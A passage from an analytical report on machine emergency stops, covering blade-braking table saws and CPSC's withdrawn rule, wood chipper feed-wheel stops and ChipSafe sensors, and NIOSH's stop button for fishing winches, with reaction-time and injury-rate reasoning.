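The US company SawStop makes the best-known blade-braking system. Cox describes how it works in *Sawstop PCS31230-TGP252 Tablesaw*, a guide for users of a university workshop. The blade carries a small electrical signal, which changes when skin touches the blade because the human body conducts electricity. The system then drives an aluminium brake into the teeth and stops the blade in less than 5 milliseconds. The blade's momentum also pulls it below the table, away from the hand.

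Bosch's saw used an explosive charge to fire the blade downwards without damaging it, but a US trade agency barred its import in 2017 because it infringed two SawStop patents. The Felder Group's system senses a hand near the blade before contact and uses electromagnets to throw the blade below the table. Felder saws with this system cost more than $25,000, according to CPSC.

In tests by CPSC staff, a machine pushed an artificial finger into the blade at 1 metre per second. In 11 runs per saw, the cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 mm deep on the SawStop and 1.8 to 2.5 mm deep on the Bosch. All were shallower than the proposed limit of 3.5 mm, which is UL's 4 mm minus the thickness of the outer skin. Depth increased linearly with approach speed. If it is roughly proportional to speed, a 2.5 mm cut would be about 6 mm deep at 2.5 metres per second. A cut that deep may need surgery, but it is much less serious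 than losing the finger.

The evidence from real use is also good, though most of it comes from the manufacturer. SawStop gave CPSC data on more than 7,000 activations, none of which resulted in a severe injury. Among medically treated blade injuries, 9.1% are amputations. At that rate, those contacts would have caused about 640 amputations. The real number prevented is probably lower, because people who barely nick a finger on an ordinary saw may never see a doctor, and the 9.1% rate leaves out anyone who doesn't.

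These records include successes, which accident records for emergency stops almost always leave out. Each activation uses up a brake cartridge, which stores data the company can read. We can also judge more easily what would have happened without the stop, since the spinning blade would have cut deeper into the finger. The records still depend partly on customers' accounts, and customers may be less likely to report some injuries than others. UL examined an earlier set of 1,316 entries and noted some injuries that needed more serious treatment. SawStop warns in its manual that serious injury is still possible.

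There is no good measurement of how much the technology reduces injuries across all saws. In its cost-benefit analysis, CPSC assumed that the technology would eliminate 90% of the cost of blade-contact injuries. That figure is a judgement based on the tests and SawStop's data, with some allowance for fast contacts, disabled systems and careless use. Nobody had compared injury rates on otherwise similar saws with and without the system.

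National injury figures can't show whether saws that brake on contact prevent injuries. US emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade-contact injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend in between. CPSC concluded from these figures that a new type of removable blade guard, which became standard in 2010, had not reduced injuries. Saws that brake on contact have been on sale since 2004, but they have mostly been expensive models. Each annual estimate has a margin of error of about 20%, so even if these saws prevented a few hundred injuries a year, the reduction would be too small to detect in the totals.

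The case for sensing is stronger because people take blade guards off, and a blade that stops on contact still protects them. In CPSC's *Petition for Performance Standards for Table Saws* (2006), the petitioners said people remove guards because they hide the cut, get in the way of narrow pieces, have to come off for grooves, and are hard to put back. An industry analysis of 299 later accidents found that 35% involved saws with the new guards, and that more than half of those users had removed the guard before the injury.

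### Light curtains and mining machines

Response times and hand speeds show when a light curtain should work, but measured reductions in injuries are hard to find. Part-revolution presses can use curtains and full-revolution presses cannot, so simply comparing presses with and without curtains would mix up the effect of the curtain with that of the clutch.

With proximity detection, a miner wears a device that the mining machine can locate, and the machine stops when the miner gets too close. This removes the delay of about two seconds that Sammarco and colleagues measured. At 33 cm per second, a machine that detects a miner and stops within half a second travels at most 17 cm, about a quarter of the distance it covers before an unaided person notices.

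Choosing the size of the danger zone is the difficult part. Operators have to work near the machine to see what it is cutting, so a large zone would stop it constantly. A small zone leaves little room for errors in locating the miner, or for a miner who walks towards the machine.

It would also take years to show that the system saves lives. Sammarco and colleagues counted 33 deaths over about 27 years, or 1.2 a year. At that rate, two years without a death would happen by chance about one time in eleven. People have also called for automatic stops on wood chippers, where deaths are again too rare for a quick test.

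### False trips, bypassing and cost

An automatic stop that halts a machine needlessly gives people a motive to disable it. Wet wood and aluminium can trigger SawStop's system because they conduct electricity, as a hand does. Each false trip costs about $95 for a new cartridge and $30 to $90 for a new blade, and work stops while somebody fits them. SawStop saws therefore have a bypass mode for conductive materials, which turns off whenever the saw restarts. This reset makes it harder to leave the protection off by accident, but someone who expects false trips can still bypass it for every cut.

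CPSC argued that most users would have little reason to do so, since the system does not interfere with ordinary cutting. SawStop estimated from sales of replacement cartridges that a saw's brake fires about once in nine years, including activations that save a finger. CPSC used this figure in its analysis. If it is right, false trips are rare for most people, though they could be much more common for somebody who often cuts damp timber.

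Factory workers do bypass safety devices. In a Swedish study described in the ILO Encyclopaedia, workers had disengaged or bypassed a safety device in 12 of 75 accidents with automated machinery. The study doesn't show how often people bypass devices when no accident follows. The workers wanted to clear a problem without delaying production. The stiffer spring on the Quebec printing press was fitted for the same reason, and it stopped unwanted trips but later contributed to a death. Making a device more reliable may therefore improve safety more than making it more sensitive.

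People may also take more risks if they trust the brake. CPSC could not predict whether saw users would become careless, though it pointed out that few would want even a shallow cut from a spinning blade. Carelessness would matter most for injuries the brake cannot prevent, such as being hit by a board the blade throws back.

Cost was the larger obstacle to a US rule. CPSC expected the price of the cheapest saws to more than double, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17% to 50%. Some people who didn't buy a new saw might keep an old one or cut boards with a more dangerous tool. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), written on behalf of small firms, called the analysis of the rule's effect on them deficient. There was also concern that manufacturers would have to license patents from SawStop, whose founders had asked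 for the rule.

CPSC put the cost of blade-contact injuries at $3.97 billion a year, more than two-thirds of it for pain and suffering, and estimated that the rule would produce net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Those net benefits are somewhat too high because the final table uses the benefits of a 100% effective system instead of the 90% effectiveness CPSC assumed. Correcting this gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. The benefits would still be well above the costs unless the system is much less effective than the tests suggest or people value avoiding these injuries far less than CPSC assumed.

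The rule never took effect. The inventor and his colleagues petitioned for it in 2003, and the CPSC published proposals in 2017 and 2023. According to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*, the Federal Trade Commission recommended dropping the rule in 2025, and the National Consumers League opposed this. The CPSC's new leadership announced the withdrawal in *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings*, objecting to rules that impose unnecessary costs or reduce competition and choice.

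The withdrawal became formal on 29 September 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives no new evidence about injuries or how well the brakes work. It says any future rule would have to start with a new proposal. None appears to have followed by December 2026.

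## Wood chippers: laboratory tests against the accident record

Wood chippers are a good test of the timing account because the evidence seems to conflict. In a laboratory, volunteers moved the stop bar in time in every trial where a branch dragged one of their hands towards the feed wheels. Yet chippers have pulled in and killed dozens of American workers, even though the US industry standard requires a stop bar.

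### The machine and its stops

A worker lays a branch on the chipper's feed tray and pushes it into a hopper. Powered feed wheels grip the branch and pull it into a spinning disc or drum that carries the knives. *Occupational fatal injuries associated with mobile hand-fed wood chippers* (Zhu and Gelberg, 2018) reports that the wheels pull at 1.5 to 2 feet (46 to 61 cm) a second.

The emergency stops act on the feed wheels, not the disc, which can take several minutes to come to rest. The wheels have little momentum. When Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, tested a chipper in August 2015, its wheels stopped in a fraction of a second. Stopping them therefore takes little of the time available. Once stopped, the wheels also form a barrier in front of the knives.

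The main control is the feed control bar, which runs across the top and down both sides of the hopper opening. OSHA's *Hazards of Wood Chippers* (2008) describes bars that stop the feed wheels in the middle position and reverse them when a worker pushes further towards the machine. But on the chipper involved in a 1997 death in Virginia, described in NIOSH's *Tree Trimming Crew Leader Caught In Wood Chipper*, pushing the bar forward made the wheels feed and pulling it back reversed them. Someone being dragged forwards would probably find it easier to push than to pull, and a full push on that machine would have kept the wheels feeding.

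British Columbia addresses this problem in its rule for newer chippers, which requires the wheels to stop or reverse whether a worker pushes the bar all the way forward or pulls it all the way back (quoted in Sum, 2016, *Petition number 549*, a Cal/OSHA memo).

Some manufacturers add other devices. A panic bar has grab bars in front of and behind the feed control bar and stops the wheels when grabbed. "Last-chance cables" hang inside the hopper and reverse the wheels when pulled, but OSHA warns that branches can tangle with them and make them hard to find. A bottom feed stop bar runs along the lower edge of the feed tray and cuts the power when pressed with a force of 34 pounds (about 150 newtons). A person being dragged against the tray can press the bar that hard with their legs without deciding to, so it can work as an automatic stop.

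### Deaths from 1982 to 2016

Zhu and Gelberg of the New York State Department of Health searched four accident databases and news reports for deaths connected with chippers. They found 113 worker deaths in the United States from 1982 to 2016. Falling limbs, flying parts and other objects killed 57, and 41 died in caught-in accidents. Branches drew in 37 of the 41, and ropes or winch cables caught the other four.

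Coworkers were present in 30 of the 41 cases and absent in two, and the sources had no information on the other nine. Of the 30 deaths with coworkers present, someone saw nine, nobody saw 14, and there was no information about the other seven. Zhu and Gelberg suggest that coworkers often did not see the death because feeding a chipper is fast work that keeps people moving between the machine and the pile of branches.

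In seven cases coworkers reversed the wheels, but the victims already had fatal injuries. A study of deaths would leave out any reversal that saved a life.

Even the number of caught-in deaths is uncertain. OSHA counted 39 chipper deaths from 1996 to 2005 and attributed 78% of them, or about 30, to people being caught in the machine. Zhu and Gelberg found 18 caught-in deaths in the longer period from 1992 to 2006. OSHA may have included larger machines that workers do not feed by hand, but it doesn't say whether it did.

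One of the 2016 deaths shows how little a nearby crew may see. *A 23-Year-Old Worker Pulled into a Wood Chipper on His First Day*, a report from New York's programme for investigating deaths at work (NY FACE), describes a man who had never done tree work. That morning his employer had shown him how to use the feed control bar and the last-chance cables. A security camera later filmed him reaching into the hopper and pushing small debris in by hand.

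At the next site, five other people were working around the worker who was killed, but none of them saw the chipper catch him. The employer and a man up a tree had seen him standing beside it within about a minute before the accident, and the crane operator had looked away for only a few seconds. They turned round when the chipper made a strange noise, and the employer switched it off, but the worker was already dead. The manufacturer later examined the chipper and found no defect that might have contributed.

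### How long a person has

The New York chipper had a 30-inch feed tray and a 36-inch hopper, so someone at the end of the tray was 66 inches from the wheels. At 2 feet a second, that person would reach the wheels in 2.75 seconds. The last-chance cables were 18 inches from the wheels, which is 0.75 seconds at the same speed.

The last column of the table gives estimates of how many people would react too slowly, based on the lognormal curve fitted earlier to Sugimoto's robot experiment. These estimates are rough because his subjects were stopping a robot arm with a button and nothing was pulling on them.

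| Where the caught hand is | Distance to the wheels | Time available | Reactions too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the feed tray | 66 in (168 cm) | 2.75 s | under 1% |
| Hopper opening | 36 in (91 cm) | 1.5 s | 4% |
| Level with the cables | 18 in (46 cm) | 0.75 s | 20% |
| Reaching in, a foot from the wheels | 12 in (30 cm) | 0.5 s | 39% |

How long a worker has to stop the machine depends on where they are caught. A worker whose glove snags at the end of the tray has more than five times as long as one pushing twigs in by hand a foot from the wheels. Another inexperienced worker on the New York crew suspected that the victim had been pushing twigs in by hand.

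Zhu and Gelberg say that a trapped person has 0.75 seconds to pull a last-chance cable. That is too pessimistic for somebody caught further out, who has another two seconds to realise what is happening and get the free hand ready, and may then need only a few tenths of a second to grab the cable once it is within reach. Somebody already reaching into the hopper may have less than 0.75 seconds.

A stop can also save a life after the wheels have reached the hand. If the wheels keep pulling at the same speed, they take about 1.15 seconds to draw in a 70 cm arm. Pulling the cable in that time would probably be too late to save the hand but could keep the rest of the body out of the machine.

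The same calculation shows how close a coworker must be to stop the machine in time. If the machine catches a hand at the hopper opening, the wheels take in the whole arm in about 2.65 seconds. A coworker who is watching needs about 0.7 seconds to react and operate a stop within reach, which leaves about two seconds to run, enough to cover about 6 metres. Anyone who has to look round first can cover less. In a 2005 case that NY FACE investigated, the owner was up a tree when he heard a worker yell and saw the chipper pulling the worker in. The owner climbed down but was too late to help.

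### Sixty successes in sixty trials

In *Tree Chipper Human Perception-Reaction Testing* (2009), Brickman and Purswell tested whether a person could operate the feed control bar in time. Brickman worked for Engineering Systems Inc. in Illinois and Purswell for Purswell & Purswell in Colorado. They don't say who paid for the tests.

The subjects were ten men who had never operated a commercial chipper. Each stood with both feet on the ground, facing a hopper 36 inches deep. The researchers tied one of his gloved wrists to a branch, and he held the branch further back with his other hand. A motor then pulled the branch in without warning at 2 feet a second, the same speed as the New York chipper. As soon as the man felt the pull, he had to let go with his untied hand and push the bar into reverse.

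Each man did this six times, from the left, centre and right of the hopper with each wrist tied in turn. In all 60 trials, he moved the bar in less than the 1.5 seconds his tied hand would have taken to reach the wheels. Brickman and Purswell describe every time as "considerably less" than that but do not publish the individual times.

The volunteers had less time than a worker caught at the end of the New York chipper's tray, and they were as new to chippers as the man who died there. Thirteen of the 17 victims under 25 in Zhu and Gelberg's study died in caught-in accidents, but the laboratory result suggests that inexperience alone does not make people too slow to use the bar. Young workers may be at greater risk because employers often have them feed the chipper, or because nobody has taught them where to stand.

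Sixty successes are still compatible with a fair number of failures. If the bar fails in a share f of emergencies, and the trials are independent, then:

Chance of 60 successes in a row = (1 − f)^60

If the failure rate were 4.9%, the chance of 60 successes would be 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the tests therefore rule out failure rates above about 5% but not lower ones. Sugimoto's figures imply that 4% of reactions would be too slow at the hopper opening. The tests don't rule out a 4% failure rate, because about one experiment in twelve would still produce 60 successes at that rate.

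The trials were probably not independent either, because each man supplied six of them. Someone with quick reactions is likely to succeed every time, and after the first trial he knows what the pull feels like. At the extreme, if each man either always succeeded or always failed, the experiment would contain only ten independent results. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with up to 26% of people being too slow.

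The trials also ended when the bar moved, so they leave out the time the wheels take to stop. If that were 0.2 seconds, a branch moving at full speed would travel another 12 cm. Without the individual times, it is impossible to tell how many of the men had 0.2 seconds to spare.

### Why the volunteers succeeded where workers died

The volunteers knew that the branch would pull, which hand it would pull and how to respond, though not exactly when it would happen. They had no other task. A worker feeding branches has to notice that one branch, unlike the hundreds before it, has caught a sleeve. The machine is loud, and the worker may be looking for the next branch. Zhu and Gelberg add that fear, confusion and panic can hinder the worker's response. This is plausible, but neither study measured it.

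The volunteers also had a free hand and were standing upright. Zhu and Gelberg describe victims who slipped or fell before the branches pulled them in, and others who were pushed from behind by moving branches. Seven victims were standing on the feed tray and kicking material in. A worker who falls from the tray may be unable to find the bar even with both hands free.

The most important difference may be whether workers could reach the bar. In the laboratory, every volunteer could reach it easily, including those standing at the centre. NIOSH's *A Tree Trimmer Dies When He is Pulled into a Wood Chipper* describes a death in California in 2008. The investigator concluded that a worker directly in front of the feed table could not reach the bar, although one at the side could easily. A passing driver had seen the victim, who had more than 16 years' experience, standing in line with the chute.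 His only coworker was above him in a raised bucket. The chipper had both a control bar and last-chance cables, but nobody tested the bar before taking the machine apart, so it may not have been working.

The feed tray probably explains why the centre position was safe in the laboratory but not in California. Brickman and Purswell do not mention a tray, and they started each trial with the tied hand at the hopper opening. On the New York chipper, a person at the end of the tray would have been 76 cm from the opening. By the proportions in Durante's model, a man of the volunteers' average height has an arm about 78 cm long, so he could barely reach the bar even if it were at shoulder height. The branch would drag him closer, but by then he might have lost his balance. A longer tray gives a person more time but puts the bar further away.

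OSHA describes a similar death near Denver. The operator usually stood at the side so that he could reach the bar, but this time he was in front, and a branch may have caught the cuff of his glove. His chipper met the industry standard for emergency stops. In the Virginia case, the NIOSH investigators thought it "possible but unlikely" that a person caught by the feed wheels could work the bar, because of the bar's position. Nobody saw that accident either, as the victim's two coworkers were behind the house.

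WorkSafeBC's *Ground worker pulled into mobile wood chipper* (2005) lists the absence of a panic bar as a cause of a groundsman's death in British Columbia. This is unusual, since a missing emergency stop was not among the main causes in Chinniah's Quebec series. A panic bar would have given him a chance, but it might not have saved him. He was probably near the front of the feed table, as were the men in California and Denver, who died on machines with control bars.

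Death records leave out every successful stop, which is the other part of the explanation. If the bar works 95% of the time, which the laboratory result allows, the 41 deaths would imply about 820 emergencies over 35 years, or 23 a year across the United States. That is not implausible for such a widely used machine. But the 41 deaths are also compatible with 82 emergencies and a bar that works half the time.

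European officials seem to have given too little weight to this problem. The French Ministry of Agriculture reviewed chipper accidents and reported that in every case the victims had been unable to operate the protective devices, or the devices had failed. This would be true of almost any collection of serious accidents. France objected to the European chipper standard, and the European Commission agreed in its *Commission Implementing Decision* that the standard fell short of the legal safety requirements. The objection itself was reasonable, because the standard did not properly consider people who are caught and cannot reach the stop.

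Nonfatal injuries account for part of the gap between the deaths and the successes. In TCI Magazine's *An Analysis of Wood-Chipper Nonfatal Injuries* (2021), the forestry professor John Ball estimates that about 200 US tree workers a year go to hospital emergency departments with chipper injuries. In 14% of these cases, or about 28 a year, the rollers pulled in a hand, arm, leg or foot and the knives cut it off. Zhu and Gelberg's figures for 2002 to 2016 average two caught-in deaths a year.

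In those 28 cases, the victim or a coworker may have operated a stop before the chipper could pull in the rest of the body, or the pull may have ended when the knives cut through the limb. Ball does not say how many cases ended each way. If emergency stops ended the pull in even a third of them, they would have limited more injuries each year than there were caught-in deaths.

### The case for automatic stops

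Zhu and Gelberg conclude that chippers need automatic stops. They argue that a person caught in a chipper has only seconds, may have no free hand and may panic, while coworkers are rarely close enough or looking in the right direction. Their study can't establish how often the existing controls fail, but the investigations show that some people could not be helped by any manual stop, which is enough to support their argument.

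The best-documented system is ChipSafe. The worker wears magnets in gloves, bracelets, anklets or shoe inserts, and two metal plates in the hopper detect the magnets and stop the wheels. Jeff Buchanan, who runs a tree-cutting company and shares the patents, petitioned California in 2015 to require such a device. ChipSafe cost about $4,000 with installation.

In Cal/OSHA's test, the outer edges of the plates were 24 inches from the wheels and the inner edges 10 inches. A hand moving at 2 feet a second would take one second to travel from the outer edge to the wheels. That should be enough time for wheels that stop in a fraction of a second, because nobody has to react first.

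The sensors responded best to fast movements. At very slow speeds, especially near the top and bottom of the hopper, they missed the glove. This may not matter much for a worker being dragged in by a branch at full speed. It matters more for someone slowly pushing twigs towards the wheels, whose hand could pass the plates undetected and have only inches left to travel when the wheels catch it. Workers can also lose the magnets or leave them off, and Cal/OSHA worried that the system might then give them a false sense of security.

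The *Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* (2016), from the board that writes California's safety rules, did not make the device compulsory. The board's staff wanted it to pass recognised reliability tests first. The board asked Cal/OSHA to look for alternatives, and Sum's memo lists several, including radio tags and the bottom feed stop bar. Buchanan had also sent Cal/OSHA a newspaper article about someone whose life the bottom bar saved as a chipper was pulling them in, but this is a single case reported third-hand.

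In January 2019, members of an advisory committee agreed that sensing technology was not yet mature enough to require on all chippers, according to the board's *Minutes of the Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Josh Chard of the manufacturer Altec estimated that there might be only one death per 70 million hours of use.

In October the committee disagreed about whether workers bypass bottom stop bars. The *Advisory Committee Minutes for General Industry Safety Orders, Sections 3420 and 3424* (2019) record one business owner's complaint that the bars would constantly shut off the machine and that workers would bypass them. A representative of a large tree company replied that its inspectors check for bypassing and that it was not happening. The minutes give no figures from either side. Members also preferred automatic devices that stop the wheels without reversing them, because Buchanan feared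 that reversal could roll a trapped person back into the machine.

A later draft from the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2024) goes further, requiring both a device that works on contact and a sensing system. Employers without both would have to post an attendant, with no other duties, within immediate reach of the control bar. The board had not adopted the draft by December 2024, when Nelmida sent it and the minutes to committee members (*Advisory committee meeting for General Industry Safety Orders, Sections 3420 and 3424*, 2024).

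The attendant could reach the bar when a caught worker couldn't, which is why the investigators in Virginia and California also recommended having a second person near it. The attendant could also prevent some emergencies by telling workers not to reach into the hopper. Staying alert would be harder. Fukaya found that people reacted more slowly after watching a robot for two minutes, and a chipper attendant would have to watch for much longer. If Chard's estimate is right and chippers catch 20 people for every one who dies, there would be one emergency every 3.5 million hours, and an attendant working 2,000 hours a year could expect to wait 1,750 years for one.

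Deaths are too rare to show whether automatic stops work. At Chard's rate, 10,000 chippers each running 500 hours a year would cause one death in 14 years even without the new device. Laboratory tests would be much faster. A machine could pull a dummy hand wearing the magnets into the hopper at different speeds, heights and angles, much as CPSC's testers pushed artificial fingers into saw blades. About 300 pulls without a failure would show that the failure rate under those conditions was below 1%, and about 3,000 would show it was below 0.1%. The slow movements near the top and bottom of the hopper would need a separate series of tests.

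A more realistic human test could use the same rig to give each volunteer a single unexpected pull after an hour of feeding branches over a tray of normal length. Some volunteers could have both hands occupied.

Only use at work can show whether people wear the magnets and leave the system switched on. The California draft would make employers test the sensors at the start of every shift, keep the results for five years and report any injury at the feed wheels or knives within five days. ChipSafe could also log each time it trips, to record when it may have prevented an injury. A worker already has to reset it with a magnet after each trip.

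## Fishing winches: an emergency stop built for the person caught

The best-documented case in favour of an emergency stop comes from Alaskan salmon boats. Anyone caught in the winch on those boats could not reach its ordinary control, so NIOSH engineers put a stop button on the winch itself. Crews used the button routinely, and on one boat it probably saved a man from serious injury. But few owners have bought one, and nobody has compared injury rates on boats with and without the button.

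### The capstan winch and its distant control

A purse seiner catches fish by surrounding a school with a net. A rope called the purse line runs through rings along the bottom of the net, and hauling it in closes the net under the fish like a drawstring bag. The crew haul the line with a capstan winch, which has a bare rotating drum and usually stands in the middle of the deck. A fisherman wraps the line round the drum by hand, often while the drum is turning.

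The winch's torque is up to 1,000 foot-pounds (1,360 newton metres), according to *Reducing Commercial Fishing Deck Hazards with Engineering Solutions for Winch Design* (Lincoln, Lucas and colleagues, 2008). That torque produces a pull of about 1.4 tonnes at the surface of a drum 20 cm across.

The winch's control lever is on the wall behind the wheelhouse, about 1.5 metres from the drum, which is roughly twice the length of a man's arm. The lever stays where the fisherman puts it, so the winch keeps turning while he handles the line.

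Lincoln and colleagues describe two deaths. In June 2002 a captain in Prince William Sound reached across the winch, and the line caught his raincoat sleeve. He called for help, and two crewmen ran from the stern to the controls, but he had gone round the drum three times before it stopped. He died the next day. The winch typically turns 40 to 60 times a minute, so three turns take 3 to 4.5 seconds, about as long as a coworker would need to react and run 10 metres. In October 2003 a captain working alone near Homer was caught in the same type of winch. Searchers found his body several days later.

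Winches elsewhere have had the same fault. In December 2022 a New Zealand skipper climbed over a running winch to get into the wheelhouse, and the rope pulled in his leg. TAIC, the country's transport accident investigator, found that the winch's only control was inside the wheelhouse.

### Why the engineers chose a button

The engineers considered guards, automatic stops and hold-to-run controls, none of which needs the victim to press anything, and discussed them with fishermen and winch manufacturers. McKibbin and Woodward (2006), in *Development of an Emergency Stop System for a Hydraulic Deck Winch*, explain why none of them suited this deck:

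- A guard would block the lines, which reach the drum from almost any angle and sometimes from two directions at once.
- A pressure mat would respond to coiled rope, or to fish falling out of the net, as if a person were standing on it.
- Rain and spray would interrupt the beams of a light curtain.

A hold-to-run lever would occupy a hand that the fisherman needs for the line. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) was more favourable to such a lever in its *Report on the investigation of a fatal accident to the skipper* (2015), about a man who died while dredging for scallops alone in 2014. The winch on his boat, the Ronan Orla, had pulled him onto a rotating drum. The report concluded that an emergency stop "might" have let him stop the winch, whereas a lever that returned to the stopped position when released would have prevented the accident.

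Both views can be right. The skipper probably had to start the winch, pull on a rope wrapped round one drum and then release the brake on another. He could hardly have done all this alone with a self-returning lever, so the lever would have protected him partly by forcing him to hire a crewman or change his method. The NIOSH engineers wanted a device that owners would accept without changing how they fished.

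### From the button to a locked drum

The button sits on top of one of the winch's horns, the fixed arms that guide the line. McKibbin and Woodward chose the port horn because it best suited a right-handed fisherman hauling from starboard, the most common arrangement. Someone caught on the other side might find it harder to reach. The circuit can take extra buttons, for instance in the wheelhouse or along the rail.

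The prototype used a waterproof button made for pedestrian crossings. A cone-shaped steel ring surrounded it so that lines would slide over the button without pressing it. Nobody seems to have measured whether the ring makes the button slower to press, as surrounds on other stop buttons do.

Pressing the button sets off this sequence:

1. The button closes a circuit and operates a relay. The button springs back, but the relay holds the stop command.
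2. The relay switches an electrically operated valve between the control lever and the winch's hydraulic motor.
3. The valve blocks the oil flowing to and from the motor. The trapped oil acts as a brake and locks the drum.
4. The drum stays locked until someone presses a separate reset button beside the control lever.

Lincoln and colleagues say that the drum locks almost instantly unless the motor's seals are badly worn. If the seals are worn and the line is pulling hard, the drum may turn backwards, which they suggest could unwind the victim. If the drum holds, the person stays trapped until somebody cuts the line or reverses the drum.

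The reset is the weakest part of the design. The control lever stays in its running position after an emergency stop, so the drum may start turning again if someone resets the system without moving the lever to neutral. ISO's rules forbid such a restart. The engineers put the reset button next to the lever so that whoever pressed it could see the lever's position and check that nobody was near the drum. That helps, but it relies on a frightened crewmate remembering to check. A switch that blocked the reset until the lever was in neutral would be safer.

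### What happens when the power fails

In the prototype, the valve needed electricity to stop the winch, so if the stop's circuit lost power, the winch kept running and the button did nothing. McKibbin and Woodward call this "reverse logic" because most industrial emergency stops halt the machine when they lose power. They chose it so that a fault in an experimental device would not stop a crew from fishing.

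The drawback is that a fault such as a broken wire can go unnoticed until somebody presses the button. With normal logic, a broken wire stops the winch, so the crew find out at once and have a reason to repair it.

After the first season, McKibbin and Woodward recommended normal logic for the next version, with hand-operated valves to bypass the stop if it failed. The bypass would let the crew keep fishing, but leaving it open would disable the stop, with no sign of this at the button. McKibbin and Woodward suggested removing the bypass once the main valve had proved reliable. The later design that Lincoln and colleagues describe uses normal logic, and the winch stops whenever the valve loses power.

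### Half a turn of the drum

Lincoln and colleagues calculate that a caught fisherman could stop the drum in less than half a turn, which they consider soon enough to limit serious injury. They assume 40 to 60 turns a minute and a response time of less than half a second. At 60 turns a minute, a slower response would let the drum turn more than halfway. The table is based on the lognormal curve fitted earlier to Sugimoto's robot experiment and on the assumption that the valve acts instantly.

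| Winch speed | Time for half a turn | Reactions too slow | Time for a full turn | Reactions too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 turns a minute | 0.75 s | 20% | 1.5 s | 4% |
| 60 turns a minute | 0.5 s | 39% | 1.0 s | 11% |

These rough percentages suggest that most people would stop the drum within a full turn, but many would not stop it within half a turn. A drum 20 cm across pulls in 63 cm of sleeve or arm per turn. The button would therefore often limit an injury rather than prevent it, and would usually keep the person's head and chest away from the drum.

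The estimates also assume that the person can reach the button. Some fishermen who survived winch accidents described being caught in ways that would have made this difficult. One told NIOSH that the drum caught the corner of his raincoat, snapped his head back and broke his neck, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Why aren't more fishermen using this lifesaving device?* (2018). Another said the winch wound in his arm and jammed him against the deck within seconds.

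An accident on a slower winch shows how much time can be lost reaching a distant control. On the Scottish scallop dredger Wanderer II in 2013, an 18-year-old deckhand put his gloved left hand against a rope on a drum turning about 24 times a minute, and the rope pulled the hand in. A crewmate heard him shout and ran to the control lever, 1.2 metres from the drum. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of a serious injury to a crew member* (2015), the crewmate then had to cut away nine or ten turns of rope, about three of which had been there before the accident. If each revolution added one turn, the winch ran for roughly 15 seconds after it caught the hand, which surgeons later had to amputate.

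At that speed, half a turn takes 1.25 seconds, and by the same curve only about 6% of people would react too slowly. A button on the winch might have saved the hand, though the first half turn could already have crushed it.

### Five months on the Lake Bay

NIOSH installed the prototype in June 2005 on the Lake Bay, a 17.7-metre purse seiner from Seattle whose skipper, Bud Marrese, had volunteered to test it. The crew fished for salmon until mid-November. During those five months, the stop worked without a malfunction and nobody got caught in the winch.

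The crew nevertheless used the button routinely to stop the drum, because they found pressing it quicker than walking to the control lever. It was especially useful when the purse line crossed over itself and began to tangle. They still had to walk to the lever to restart the winch, but by then the line was no longer fouling.

McKibbin and Woodward see two safety benefits in routine use of the button. Each press tests the system, so the crew would soon discover a fault. This matters most for the prototype, in which a loss of power would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Routine use also makes reaching for the button a habit, which the engineers hoped would make people faster in an emergency.

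Routine use should also make people more willing to press the emergency stop when they are unsure. Unlike robot operators under pressure to keep the line moving, the Lake Bay's crew only had to walk a few steps to the reset button after a needless stop, and they already saw stopping the winch as part of the job.

The habit probably helps in a real entanglement, but nobody has tested how far it carries over. In ordinary use, a fisherman sees a tangled line and presses the stop with a free hand while standing upright. A caught fisherman may have to use the other hand while the drum pulls him off balance.

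NIOSH later fitted the stop to two more boats. Lincoln and colleagues report that those crews also liked it and stopped the winch faster when something went wrong with the lines. People occasionally pressed the button by accident with a hand or elbow but could reset it quickly. NIOSH's *Reducing Deck Hazards on Commercial Fishing Vessels* confirms that none of the three boats had an entanglement during the 2005 to 2007 seasons, so the trials tested whether the stop was reliable and convenient but not whether it could save anyone.

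### The stop on the Norisle

The first documented rescue came later, on the salmon seiner Norisle. Its captain, Pat Glaab, had installed an emergency stop on the deck winch. Crowley, a former editor at the trade magazine National Fisherman, writes that the purse line suddenly tightened as a crewman walked over it, throwing him head first onto the winch. The man working the hydraulic controls didn't see it, but Glaab saw it from the rail and hit the button. The crew freed the man and went back to fishing.

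NIOSH's *Fishing Safety Success Story* (2018), a video in which the crew describe the incident, presents this as an injury prevented. That is probably right, since the man was already on a running winch and the drum would have kept pulling.

The engineers had designed the button for the person caught, but in this case a bystander, Glaab, pressed it. Its position still mattered, because he could reach it from where he stood and the man at the ordinary control had no reason to stop the winch. The case therefore supports putting a second control on the winch, but it doesn't show that a caught fisherman can save himself.

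It is also only one case, and NIOSH, which developed the device, had good reason to publicise it. AMSEA's *I Reached Over and Hit the E-Stop* (2018), a blog post from a marine safety association in Alaska, draws the lesson that such stops prevent injuries. One rescue shows that this is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### How many people winches injure

The two main counts of winch injuries come from different fisheries, and the NIOSH stop suits only some of the winches in them.

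Lucas, Woodward and Lincoln (2013), in *Fatal and Nonfatal Injuries Involving Fishing Vessel Winches*, found 35 winch injuries, eight of them fatal, in the southern US shrimp fleet from 2000 to 2011. Injured fishermen who were alone on the boat were 5.8 times as likely to die as those who were not. This may be because a second person can stop the winch and give first aid, but it may also be partly because lone fishermen report fewer of their milder injuries to the Coast Guard.

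Only two of the eight people who died had injuries that nobody could have survived. Stopping the winch sooner might have saved some of the others. But two fishermen working alone suffocated when winch cables squeezed their chests. A stop would have helped them only if it came before the cables tightened, or if they could have freed themselves after the winch stopped.

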